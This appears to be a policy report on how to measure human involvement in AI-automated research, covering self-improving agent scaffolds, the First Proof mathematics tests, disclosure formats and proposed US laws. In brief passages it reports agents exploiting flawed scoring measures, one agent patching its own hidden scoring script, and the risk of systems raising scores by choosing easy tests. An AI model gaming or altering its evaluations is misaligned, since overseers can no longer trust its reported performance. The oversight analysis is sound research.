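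The final scaffold also helped models that were not used in its development. With $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench in the final scaffold, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original scaffold. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did not clearly benefit from the change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that checks on self-improvement should cover changes to scaffolding as well as to models. It proposes an experiment to test this, which has not been run in the paper. The ALE-Bench result supports the argument, since an audit of the model alone would have missed a gain larger than the one from switching to Fable 5 in the original scaffold.

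### What people kept fixed

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying models | Fixed | Fixed |
| The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Rewritten by AI | Rewritten by AI |
| The agent that does the rewriting | Changes as the agents evolve | Weco's human-built agent throughout the main run |
| The rule for choosing which version to build on | Fixed | Fixed |
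| Tasks and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |

The agent doing the rewriting in AIDE² never changed during the eight days, so the system is less recursive than it sounds. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues put an AI-written agent from partway through the main run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built one, using three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 with the AI-written agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. Srikanth and colleagues consider this inconclusive. The result provides no evidence that the process accelerates, but it suggests that the human-built agent could be replaced with little loss in performance.

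The hidden grade was probably a more important human contribution. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score but not on the hidden one. A loop that relied on the public score would have accepted many of these false improvements and built on them. Keeping the two scores separate may also have discouraged cheating. On tasks that played no part in selection, the rate at which agents exploited a flawed measure fell from 55% to 32%.

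The boundary between the agent and its evaluation was not completely secure. In one task, a single failed test case made the hidden scoring script crash on every case, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but it may also have raised the agent's grade. If nobody examined such patches, a harmful change to the scoring could spread to every later version.

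Both systems show that AI can rebuild much of a research agent's scaffolding when a reliable score is available. Human authorship of the original scaffolding is therefore a fairly weak objection to a demonstration that has such a score. The parts the systems cannot change are a bigger obstacle to self-sustaining research. With a frozen model, better software can only make fuller use of abilities the model already has. Neither system can replace its tasks once the agents have mastered them. Fable 5's failure with OpenClaw also suggests that rewriting scaffolding is much harder for open-ended research, where no score exists.

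Researchers have begun to let AI systems change some of these parts. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that modifies the agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve together with the agents, which would make the system less dependent on people. But a system that writes its own tests could raise its scores by choosing easy ones, so someone would still need an independent measure to tell whether its research had improved.

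## How claims of autonomy were tested in mathematics

Mathematicians have built an independent test for one part of research, proving a statement that somebody else has formulated. Their project, First Proof, began in February 2026 as an open, unpoliced challenge. The entries from OpenAI and Google DeepMind led to the best documented dispute so far over how much human involvement an "autonomous" run may contain. By June the organisers had redesigned the test so that it no longer relied on participants' accounts of their own methods.

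### The February rule

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from its eleven organisers' own research. The organisers had solved each one in about five pages or less but had put none of the answers online, so an AI could not look them up. Anyone could try the questions from February 5 until February 13, when the organisers released their proofs.

The project's website said that "the AI should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content". The system also had to isolate the core of the problem without human help. The rule therefore forbids hints and much steering, since telling a system where to look helps it find the core. It doesn't mention how many attempts a team may make, who may choose among them, or what software people may build around the model.

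The organisers requested full transcripts but did not require them. In their own trials they gave each public model a single attempt, to keep the protocol clear, although they expected that further conversation would produce better answers. Those models proved two of the ten statements, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, and outside groups with elaborate scaffolding proved one more. OpenAI and Google together solved about eight, at least partially. Their better results might have come from better models, better scaffolding or undisclosed help from mathematicians.

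### What OpenAI and DeepMind did

During the First Proof challenge, OpenAI's staff tried successive versions of a model that was still in training. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that they sometimes suggested the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. After experts had read some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI described the supervision as limited and admitted that the process was "not as clean" as a controlled evaluation should be. It later published example prompts, but these simulate the interactions instead of recording them.

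*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure. The DeepMind team pasted the problems unchanged into two versions of Aletheia, the mathematics agent from the Erdős sweep, with different base models. Gemini Deep Think then used a fixed prompt to check the answers and format them as papers. This step removed one wrong answer and repaired two others. The team never replied to the agents, even to ask about passages it did not understand. Experts then assessed the finished proofs, and the team named a preferred solution to each problem.

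| Human involvement | OpenAI | DeepMind | Under the February rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a strategy to retry | Sometimes | None | Probably forbidden |
| Asking for clarification after expert feedback | For some attempts | None | Unclear |
| Choosing among attempts | From "a few", for some problems | From two | Not mentioned |
| Problems probably solved | At least 5 | 6, with experts split 5 to 2 on one | |

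The blog post *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* called OpenAI's suggestions strictly against the rules. Even if the strategies came from the model, someone who picks out the promising one from several failed attempts has judged where the solution probably lies, which is very close to isolating the core of the problem. Only a run without the suggestions could show how much they helped.

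### Clarification and selection

Feng and colleagues at DeepMind found the rule ambiguous in two places. One ambiguity arises when a reviewer asks an AI to clarify a technical point in its proof and the AI responds with a more rigorous argument. They think the result could still count as autonomous, at least if the team publishes the whole exchange and observers agree that the reviewer contributed no mathematical ideas. Human authors routinely answer such questions from referees. However, on problems this difficult, only an expert can tell which points are weak enough to ask about, so the exchange still depends on an expert.

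A simple remedy would be to keep the proof as it stood before the reviewer's question and have referees grade both the original and the clarified version. If the original passes, the clarification only improved the writing. If only the clarified version passes, the question helped repair the proof, and the AI should not get credit for an unassisted solution.

The other puzzle was whether an expert may select the best of several attempts. Feng and colleagues read the rules as allowing it but thought it could give a huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability. They had used a mild form of it themselves, and they acknowledged that naming preferred solutions drew on their own expertise. Because they published the assessments of both agents, it is possible to work out how much the choice was worth:

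| How the answers are chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Always the first agent's | 4 |
| Always the second agent's | 5 |
| At random for each problem | 4.5 on average |
| The better answer to each problem | 6 |

Both agents solved problems 2, 9 and 10, and only one solved each of problems 5, 7 and 8. Choosing between their solutions at random would therefore give 4.5 correct solutions on average, three quarters of the headline score of six. The claim of "absolutely no human intervention" is accurate for how the proofs were generated, but the score depends partly on human selection between the agents' solutions.

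Selection can also save computing power. Two of the paper's co-authors, Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, solved problem 10 with the public Deep Think model by sampling its outputs and joining the best ones by hand. Their solution was as efficient as the one Aletheia had found alone, but took far less computing to find. Feng and colleagues do not call this approach strictly autonomous.

### The organisers run the systems themselves

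For the second batch, in June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, replaced trust in participants with a controlled procedure:

1. Each team handed over a system that used only publicly available models.
2. The organisers started it on a fresh cloud server with ten new problems. It had one shot and 24 hours, with no further interaction.
3. They saved the logs and later published them with the code and answers.
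4. They gave each answer a random animal name and sent it to two or three expert referees, who did not know which system had written it.
5. An editorial board rated each answer as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

This settled most of the February questions. Nobody could suggest a strategy, ask for clarification or pick the best of several outputs. A system could still make many attempts internally, but its own software had to choose among them. The organisers describe autonomy in the first batch as "not verified" and in the second as "near-guaranteed".

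| System | Answers that passed, out of 10 problems | Model costs |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with one prompt | 5 | $117 |
| Princeton's Momus | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven problems were each solved by at least one system, but the best system solved only six. Some proofs were original. ProofCouncil's answer to a question about random differential equations, for example, differed from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result.

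The systems were much worse at recognizing their failures. Of the 39 answers they submitted, 17 (44%) passed. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contained no such theorem. An answer that passed could still need human work, since "minor revisions" included mathematical errors that an expert could easily correct.

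Technical failures also affected the scores. ProofCouncil returned nothing on problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept producing errors. The organisers got ChatGPT's answer to that problem on a separate retry, and it passed. The retry involved no mathematical input, but it made a difference of one problem in ten.

The third batch used the same basic design in October 2026, with no human input during the runs. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. The organisers also introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so that returning nothing would score better than bluffing. Human help during the runs cannot explain these successes, whatever help OpenAI's model received in February.

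### What people still contributed

First Proof tests only the last stage of mathematical research. Abouzaid and colleagues say that choosing questions and developing the concepts needed to answer them are at least as important as proving the results. They have no concrete proposal for testing whether an AI can do either.

The selection of problems also helped the systems somewhat. For the second batch, contributors had to already have a proof of at most eight pages, and preliminary tests checked that AI models could understand the statement. A mathematician starting on a new question has no such assurances. Several problems also began with "prove that", which revealed the conclusion to aim for. On two problems that left the answer open, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer.

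Problem 7 shows what such a test leaves out, because people had done the most original part of the work before the test began. The problem asked whether a certain geometric object is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. All four systems correctly answered that it need not be. But Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed the problem, had said in advance that the novelty lay in the definition of the object. Once a mathematician understood the definition, the rest was fairly easy, and Sarkar's team had found a counterexample within hours.

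People also built the harnesses. *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares its system with the ChatGPT 5.5 Pro entry on the nine problems unaffected by the server errors. ProofCouncil solved six at about $350 per problem, and ChatGPT solved four at about $12 per problem. ChatGPT therefore solved two thirds as many problems without the human-built harness. In October the corresponding fraction was seven ninths, although ProofCouncil also used models other than GPT-6 Astra. Its scaffolding is closer to laboratory equipment than to a hint, because the same system had to work on ten problems from different fields.

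### The results of autumn 2026

By autumn, AI systems were solving famous open problems, but outsiders had not run these systems themselves, as they had for First Proof. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) summarize Terence Tao's complaints that companies announce successes but not failures, often omit the cost and the prompts, and leave it unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. The paper's own test uses a fixed list of problems, fixed software and a fixed budget. In the test's standard setting, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of 68 open conjectures, and four other models resolved none.

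In October, Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that the exponent must grow in proportion to *n* for every algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

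The discovery therefore satisfies the February rule more clearly than OpenAI's First Proof entry did. People also played a small part in checking the proof. It has a version in Lean, software that checks each logical step. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that AI models wrote this version, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models also compared it with the printed proof. The paper carries a label stating that humans understand "some parts" of it.

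People had formulated the hypothesis in 1999, and its importance was well known, so the model did not need to find a question worth answering. Readers also can't tell from "no human input" to the core algorithm how many attempts on this or other problems failed, or who decided which result to develop into a paper.

OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results the same month illustrates how much selection an announcement can involve. OpenAI attributed almost all of them to a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published the prompts for only ten of the results. OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed, which is still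 impressive because people had failed to solve these problems.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. Finding a deterministic algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network had been an open problem for decades. They describe the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention", in a passage that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work.

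This result would probably earn an A on DeepMind's letter scale because the AI supplied the core ideas. Whether it satisfies the February rule depends on what the "minimal" intervention was. Simplifying the proof goes beyond verification, but the discovery is still fully the AI's if the original argument was correct. Simplification would matter more in self-sustaining research, where later work might depend on someone having made the argument usable.

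The most famous result of the autumn came with a weaker claim of autonomy. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the work of an Anthropic mathematician with help from the company's AI. A result's importance is therefore a poor guide to how much of the work people did.

### Runs with and without human help

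*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports runs of Pharos, a harness that coordinates many AI workers, with and without expert hints. Running on GPT-6 Astra, Pharos found a new algebraic proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in geometry, in 19 hours and 57 minutes without human intervention. When experts supplied hints at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, about 42% less time.

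The scaffolding seems to have mattered more than mathematical guidance. GPT-6 Astra Pro had failed on the same problem in its ordinary web interface, even after many rounds of such guidance. This is only one problem, and the two attempts used different versions of the model, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more heavily guided run will do better.

An intervention can also matter without containing any mathematics. In August, Anthropic staff member Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and after another day and a half Claude had found a new lower bound related to the problem, though not a proof. The February rule would allow that prompt, but under a test that permitted only one attempt, the run would have failed. The result depended on Sumner's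 second message, but a program could easily have sent it.

### Testing AI research in the same way

Much of First Proof's procedure would work for AI research. Outsiders could run the agents on a fixed list of unpublished questions, keep the logs and report every failure. The shadow evaluations already used questions from unpublished papers. But First Proof guarantees autonomy partly by testing only public models, and the systems that matter most for warning of automated AI research are likely to be unreleased. Testing those would require companies to give outsiders access.

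It would also cost more. Running the models in First Proof's second batch cost about $9,100 in total. Forty runs at the shadow evaluations' model budget of $3,000 per run would cost $120,000, excluding GPUs.

The results would also be harder to check. A proof contains, at least in principle, everything a referee needs to judge it. Even so, Mohammed Abouzaid considered the difficulty of checking the answers one of the second batch's main findings, according to an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. A paper about a training method contains only a report of its experiments, so a referee may have to read the logs to find omitted runs, repeat the training with new random seeds, and try the method on a larger model. Lean can check a proof without human judgement, but no comparable program can establish that a training method will work on future models.

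DeepMind's two puzzles are harder to resolve in AI research, where questions are less precise than in mathematics. A request to justify one step of a proof leaves the statement to prove unchanged, but a reviewer who asks whether an effect persists in larger models may have supplied the next experiment. Selection also requires more judgement, because an expert choosing between two valid experiments has to predict which will lead to useful results, while one choosing between two proofs mainly has to decide which is correct.

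The mathematical results are still relevant to AI research because they are strong evidence that current systems can work unattended for many hours and find ideas that human experts had missed. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that original ideas must come from people. The results are much weaker evidence that a system can choose a research question when none is given, or recognize that an inconclusive experiment is not worth continuing.

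## Reporting human involvement and setting the bar for a government warning

First Proof's organisers could vouch for the systems' autonomy because they ran the tests themselves. Without such access to a company's internal models, governments depend largely on the company's account of what people and the models each did. That account has to cover more than the run the company chooses to show.

### What a record needs to contain

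Vague descriptions of human help are common, but precise ones take only a few more words:

| What to record | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, by type | "Minimal supervision" | "Two restarts, one clarification and one suggested direction; full messages attached" |
| Human hours | "The agent ran for 60 hours" | "10 hours writing the task, none during the run, 20 hours reading outputs" |
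| Expertise | "A person reviewed the results" | "A specialist in optimizers chose which result to follow up" |
| Runs discarded | "A typical run" | "We started 40 runs; 6 crashed; we report the highest-scoring one" |
| Scaffolding | "A general-purpose agent" | "Two engineers built it in March and changed three prompts in June, after it failed on this task" |

Human hours are meaningful only when counted per reported result rather than per run. Suppose a laboratory spends 10 hours writing a task, does not intervene in any of the forty runs it starts, and publishes one of them after a researcher spends half an hour reading each output. Its engineers also spent 400 hours on scaffolding that has served 1,000 runs, so these forty account for 16 of those hours. The published result took 10 + 20 + 16 = 46 hours of human work, none of which would appear in the log of the published run.

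The number of hours people spent doesn't show what they contributed, so the record also needs the type of each intervention and the expertise behind it. Any record will still miss some expert help, such as when a researcher leaves a method out of the task because a colleague mentioned over lunch that it had failed last year.

### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a short public summary, the *human-AI interaction card*. They took the idea from model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model. A card lists in order what people asked or did and what the AI returned, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. Their simplest one covers the eigenweights paper, which they graded A for autonomy:

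| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Human | Asked for the eigenweights for groups of type A, one of the standard families of symmetry groups |
| Aletheia | Gave a fully correct solution using four named techniques |
| Human | Asked the same question for type C |
| Aletheia | Gave a fully correct solution with a variant of the same tools |
| Human | Asked the same question for type D |
| Aletheia | Gave a fully correct solution with a variant of the same tools |

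A reader can see at a glance that people supplied questions but no methods. The follow-up questions needed little judgement, because a program could have worked through the list of families. The card for a paper graded C, by contrast, ends with the human authors working out the details of Aletheia's outline and devising simpler proofs.

However, the eigenweights card omits the earlier result that led to the run. An earlier model had solved a special case on an internal benchmark, which encouraged the team to give Aletheia the general question. The card also leaves out the unsuccessful attempts on other problems, the scaffolding and the time people spent checking. Adding a line with the number of problems the team had tried would fix the biggest omission.

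Cards also suit short exchanges better than long ones. Feng and colleagues accept that the template won't fit every project and suggest that authors at least publish the most important prompts and outputs. But authors who pick the important messages out of several hundred are again selecting what readers see. A card for a long AI research run would need complete counts of interventions by type and a link to the whole log.

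### The Agents4Science checklist

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, made reporting compulsory. Every paper had an AI as its first author. As Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, the human co-authors had to choose one of four categories for each stage of the work:

- A: people contributed at least 95%
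- B: people contributed 50–95%
- C: AI contributed 50–95%
- D: AI contributed at least 95%

The stages were developing the hypothesis, designing and running experiments, analysing the results, and writing. Of the 253 complete submissions, 23.3% reported D at every stage, the most common pattern. Among the 48 accepted papers, the share was 14.9%.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better work tended to involve people more, but the evidence for this is weak. The percentages correspond to about 59 submissions and seven accepted papers. At the conference's overall acceptance rate, about eleven of the 59 would have been accepted, and a shortfall of four could be chance. The share of papers reporting C or D at every stage was almost the same among submissions (56.7%) and acceptances (55.3%). People contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design than to analysis and writing.

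A bigger problem is that "contribution" could mean hours, words or ideas. *LECTOR* (2025), a paper on scheduling study sessions for learners, explains that people supplied the initial research direction and some existing papers, and that AI did the rest of the hypothesis development. That explanation is more useful than any of the four letters, because the human share was probably tiny in words but may have had a large influence on the result.

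Letters and explanations can also disagree. The checklist in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) gives B, mostly human, for hypothesis development, but the explanation credits AI agents with the entire topic and its hypotheses. The letter may be a mistake. The paper also describes the human role in the experiments as debugging, which sometimes meant switching to another AI agent or restarting from a different checkpoint. A person who picks the checkpoint may be steering the research.

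The authors estimated all these figures themselves, and they had a reason to report a high AI share because the conference was for AI-led papers. An automatic check also flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the submissions. Authors who missed those references may not have completed the checklist carefully either. Bianchi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist, and readers would learn more from even a flawed one than from the word "autonomous".

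A few plain sentences can sometimes explain human involvement better than a form. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that researchers used the system to extend a method for training neural networks, then thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript. They describe the paper as the work of human researchers using a tool, not as unaltered output of the system. They also state that they submitted only one paper to an artificial-life conference, which accepted it, so readers know the acceptance wasn't picked from many submissions.

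### What research systems disclose

Besides finding a human entry point in 21 of the 24 research systems they surveyed, Ding and colleagues recorded what each team had made public:

| What the developers disclosed | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| The number of attempts and how they selected results | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
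| A method for checking that results were new | 9 (38%) |

The two-thirds figure for selection is better than the usual complaints about cherry-picking suggest. The larger gap is in traces, the step-by-step records of runs. Without a trace, an outsider who wants to count interventions has to take the developers' word. At most nine teams had released traces, and the true number may be lower because the survey counts traces together with seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

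Ding and colleagues also had a second person classify ten of the systems independently. The two coders agreed on nine systems about which artifacts the developers had released, on six about disclosure of selection, and on only five about the level of autonomy. The second coder read only abstracts, while the first had read the full papers, so missing information probably explains some of the disagreement. But a government official who receives only a company's summary is in much the same position as the second coder. A legal duty that depended on a system's autonomy level would therefore lead to frequent disputes, unless officials could see the logs.

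### Waiting until people contribute nothing

Suppose a government nevertheless wanted a warning trigger, a milestone that obliges someone to report, review or act. The strictest version would fire only when AI research proceeded with no human involvement, so it would seldom cause a false alarm. The argument against it has three premises.

*A warning has to come before research becomes self-sustaining*, because governments need time to respond. The FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI, would give officials 180 days to write three basic sets of rules, according to a July 2026 summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). If AI progress were running at five times its normal rate, about thirty months' worth of progress would happen in that time. The timing of the warning matters less if self-sustaining research turns out to be slow, as in Eth and Davidson's "fizzle", because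 governments could then respond afterwards, but nobody can be sure beforehand that it will be slow.

*People may stay involved after the research can proceed without them.* Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that the real challenge is to automate AI research while keeping people part of the process. Researchers may also keep suggesting ideas because they enjoy it and it is their job. But competition encourages companies to drop human steps that add nothing, because doing so can save time. That would shorten the delay before the strict rule triggered a warning. The warning would then come when the company removed the last human steps and its research sped up.

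An ordinary log shows whether people took part in the research, but not whether their help was necessary. A log full of human suggestions looks the same whether the agent would have failed or succeeded without them.

If all three premises hold, a rule that requires zero human involvement may trigger a warning too late or never. The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because the removal test can directly measure whether the involvement was needed. But a government that relies on such tests has already replaced the strict rule with a different one.

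Legislation could make the problem worse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require companies to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Human involvement would never reach zero at a company that obeyed such an order, so a trigger set at zero could fire only for companies that were already breaking the law, however capable other companies' systems became. A better-worded strict rule would ignore safety oversight and count only research input, but it would still fail to trigger if researchers kept contributing ideas that the system no longer needed.

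### Sounding the alarm at ordinary assisted work

A very loose rule would have triggered a warning several model generations ago, when AI was helping to build AI but people were directing the work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's statement that its team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions.

A technical-sounding criterion for a warning doesn't necessarily help. One such criterion is "closed-loop" research, in which the results of one experiment determine the next. Nine of the 24 systems in Ding and colleagues' survey meet it, but in seven of them the loop only repeats or adjusts experiments in response to an internal score, and an eighth is a materials-science platform from 2020 that does not use a language model.

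A warning that is always active can't show officials when something has changed. If it obliged companies to halt, it would also stop a great deal of useful and fairly safe work. These objections are much weaker if the only consequence is a report. Regular figures on assisted research would take little effort to produce and would give officials a baseline against which a sudden change would stand out. How strict the bar should be therefore depends on what happens when it is met.

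Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The ban would cover everyday work at the leading laboratories if self-improvement were defined loosely, but might cover nothing yet if it were defined strictly. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, states in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that fully autonomous self-improvement, where AI systems independently drive successive generations, is not happening today. A company could truthfully keep saying this until very late in the process, even as its agents did more and more of the research.

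### What companies gain by misreporting

Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate human help. Feng and colleagues write that promoters of AI have obvious incentives to exaggerate its mathematical abilities, and that mathematicians now have a similar incentive because overstating the AI's part in their own work brings publicity. An AI company also wants to impress investors and customers. It can understate human help without lying, by leaving out discarded runs or by calling a hint a "clarification".

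Once a legal duty depends on autonomy, the company gains by overstating human help instead. It might describe routine code review as research direction, or add an approval step to an agent that doesn't need one. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 400 agent-written changes in an eight-hour day. That allows 72 seconds for each, hardly enough to understand a change, let alone judge the research behind it. But if the law requires the company to report how much work went ahead without human review, it can truthfully report that none did.

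Planting known faults among the genuine changes is a better test of whether a review is real than counting the share of proposals the reviewer rejects, which may be low because a good agent makes few bad proposals. If the reviewer catches two out of twenty planted faults, the review is mostly a formality. If the reviewer catches eighteen and the company's automatic checks catch only five, the person is doing necessary work.

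Governments could also make the two incentives offset each other by requiring one record for both purposes. If a company announced that a system had done a piece of research autonomously, regulators could treat the announcement as evidence about whether the trigger had been met. A company that exaggerated a system's autonomy would then risk meeting the trigger, and so would one that used a token reviewer but forgot to mention the reviewer in its publicity. Some companies might respond by no longer announcing such results, which is a reason to make the underlying record compulsory. Few legal duties depend on autonomy so far, so companies have had little reason to keep token reviewers.

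### Several triggers instead of one

A government doesn't have to choose a single point between the loose and strict rules. It could attach light duties to early evidence and heavy ones to late evidence, for example:

| Evidence | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Agents do a substantial share of research tasks while people steer | Report standard measurements |
| Agents complete most multi-day research tasks without steering or hints | Allow an outside body to test its systems |
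| Research keeps most of its pace for several weeks after people withdraw their research input | Undergo a government review before giving agents more computing power |
| Research continues over several cycles, including the choice of problems, without human research input | Stop until the government has approved its safeguards |

The leading companies have almost certainly reached the first row, but this does no harm because their only duty there is to report. The last row is close to the strict rule, but it is now a backstop and no longer has to provide the warning. The drawback of this design is that people can argue about four boundaries. Words such as "most" would need numerical definitions, and companies might try to stay just below the thresholds. Still, a mistake about any one boundary matters less than it would under a single trigger.

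The third row depends on *needed* involvement, so someone has to test what happens when people withdraw. A company could pick one in twenty suitable projects at random, let agents run them for a month without research help from people, and compare the results with those of the other projects. If projects are roughly equal in size, the company would lose only about 5% of that month's output even if the unaided projects produced nothing.

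This test has weaknesses. Agents on the unaided projects could borrow ideas and code from the human-led projects around them, which would make people look less necessary than they are. A company that wanted to avoid a legal duty could also make its agents do worse on the test by giving them poor scaffolding.

The more serious objection is that testing for self-sustaining research means letting agents do research unsupervised. People can partly avoid this if they keep monitoring the agents for dangerous behaviour, and can shut them down, but give no advice about the research. Safety monitoring can't be perfectly separated from research help, because a monitor who stops a run when the agents behave oddly may also save them from a useless experiment.

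### Tests run by outsiders

A company should not be the only judge of whether it has triggered a burdensome duty. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed that CAISI develop measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and certify independent assessors. Leading developers would have to undergo assessments periodically as well as before a release. The periodic assessments are important because a company can use a model for its own research long before it sells access to it.

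The proposal is much weaker on consequences. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. If CAISI lacked the staff or hardware to finish in time, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint looks like a list of obligations but is really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. OpenAI itself asks Congress to give CAISI money, authority and staff before adding new duties. Until that happens, companies could release untested models even if testing is mandatory.

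Paying the evaluators is another difficulty. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential proposal under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess laboratories periodically. The laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who wanted another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The government could reduce that problem by collecting the fees and assigning the evaluators itself.

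Anthropic's draft would also provide little warning of automated research. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of very serious harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. It could not block a model just for automating all of a company's research, even if that made each of those risks more likely.

Groups outside the industry want firmer rules. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate that audits must be mandatory and independent, arguing that voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors can help with this question only if they see logs of internal research as well as finished models.

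### Compulsory tracking

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) is the most specific proposal for tracking research automation. PolicyRisk lists it as H.R. 10180, with Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, as its sponsors. Before CAISI's parent agency could agree to test an advanced model, the developer would have to accept a duty to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to build that model. Such information could include:

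- any measure of AI use that the company already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how much of that use took place "without human review"
- the method behind the estimate

The test would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research autonomously. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the sponsors argue that the government has no reliable way to track how quickly companies are handing research over to AI. They present the bill as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

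The bill would cost little, and its request for the method as well as the estimate is sensible. As a warning system, it has three gaps. It applies only to companies that agree to have their models tested, so a company that dislikes the disclosures could decline. It sets no threshold, so rising figures wouldn't require anyone to act. It also doesn't define "human review", so the 72-second approvals would probably count.

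Companies are also hard to compare if each reports whatever measures it already keeps. In its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure and manage projects as researchers. A company with the same staff and agents that counted only half as many people as researchers would report 6.2. OpenAI supports a legal duty to track progress and has also called for shared standards of measurement, which are at least as important.

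Keeping records would add little work for the largest companies. Their agents already produce logs, and a researcher who spent five minutes a day recording interventions would lose about 1% of an eight-hour day. A small university group would find outside audits much harder to afford. Lehane wants the duties to apply only to the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier, which would address most of that concern.

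Secrecy is a stronger objection. A complete log of a research run may contain a company's most valuable unpublished ideas, and publishing it could help competitors or thieves. OpenAI's blueprint would therefore let companies remove sensitive details from their public reports, but companies could also use this permission to hide a decisive hint or thirty-nine failed runs. A reasonable compromise would be to let approved assessors read the full logs and to publish only the total numbers of hints, discarded runs and human hours, which reveal very little about how a training method works.

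### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and in how directly they deal with automated research:

| Proposal | Who tests | What it requires | Weakness as a warning of automated research |
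|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | CAISI's parent agency, by agreement | Disclosure of AI's part in building a model | No threshold, and companies can decline |
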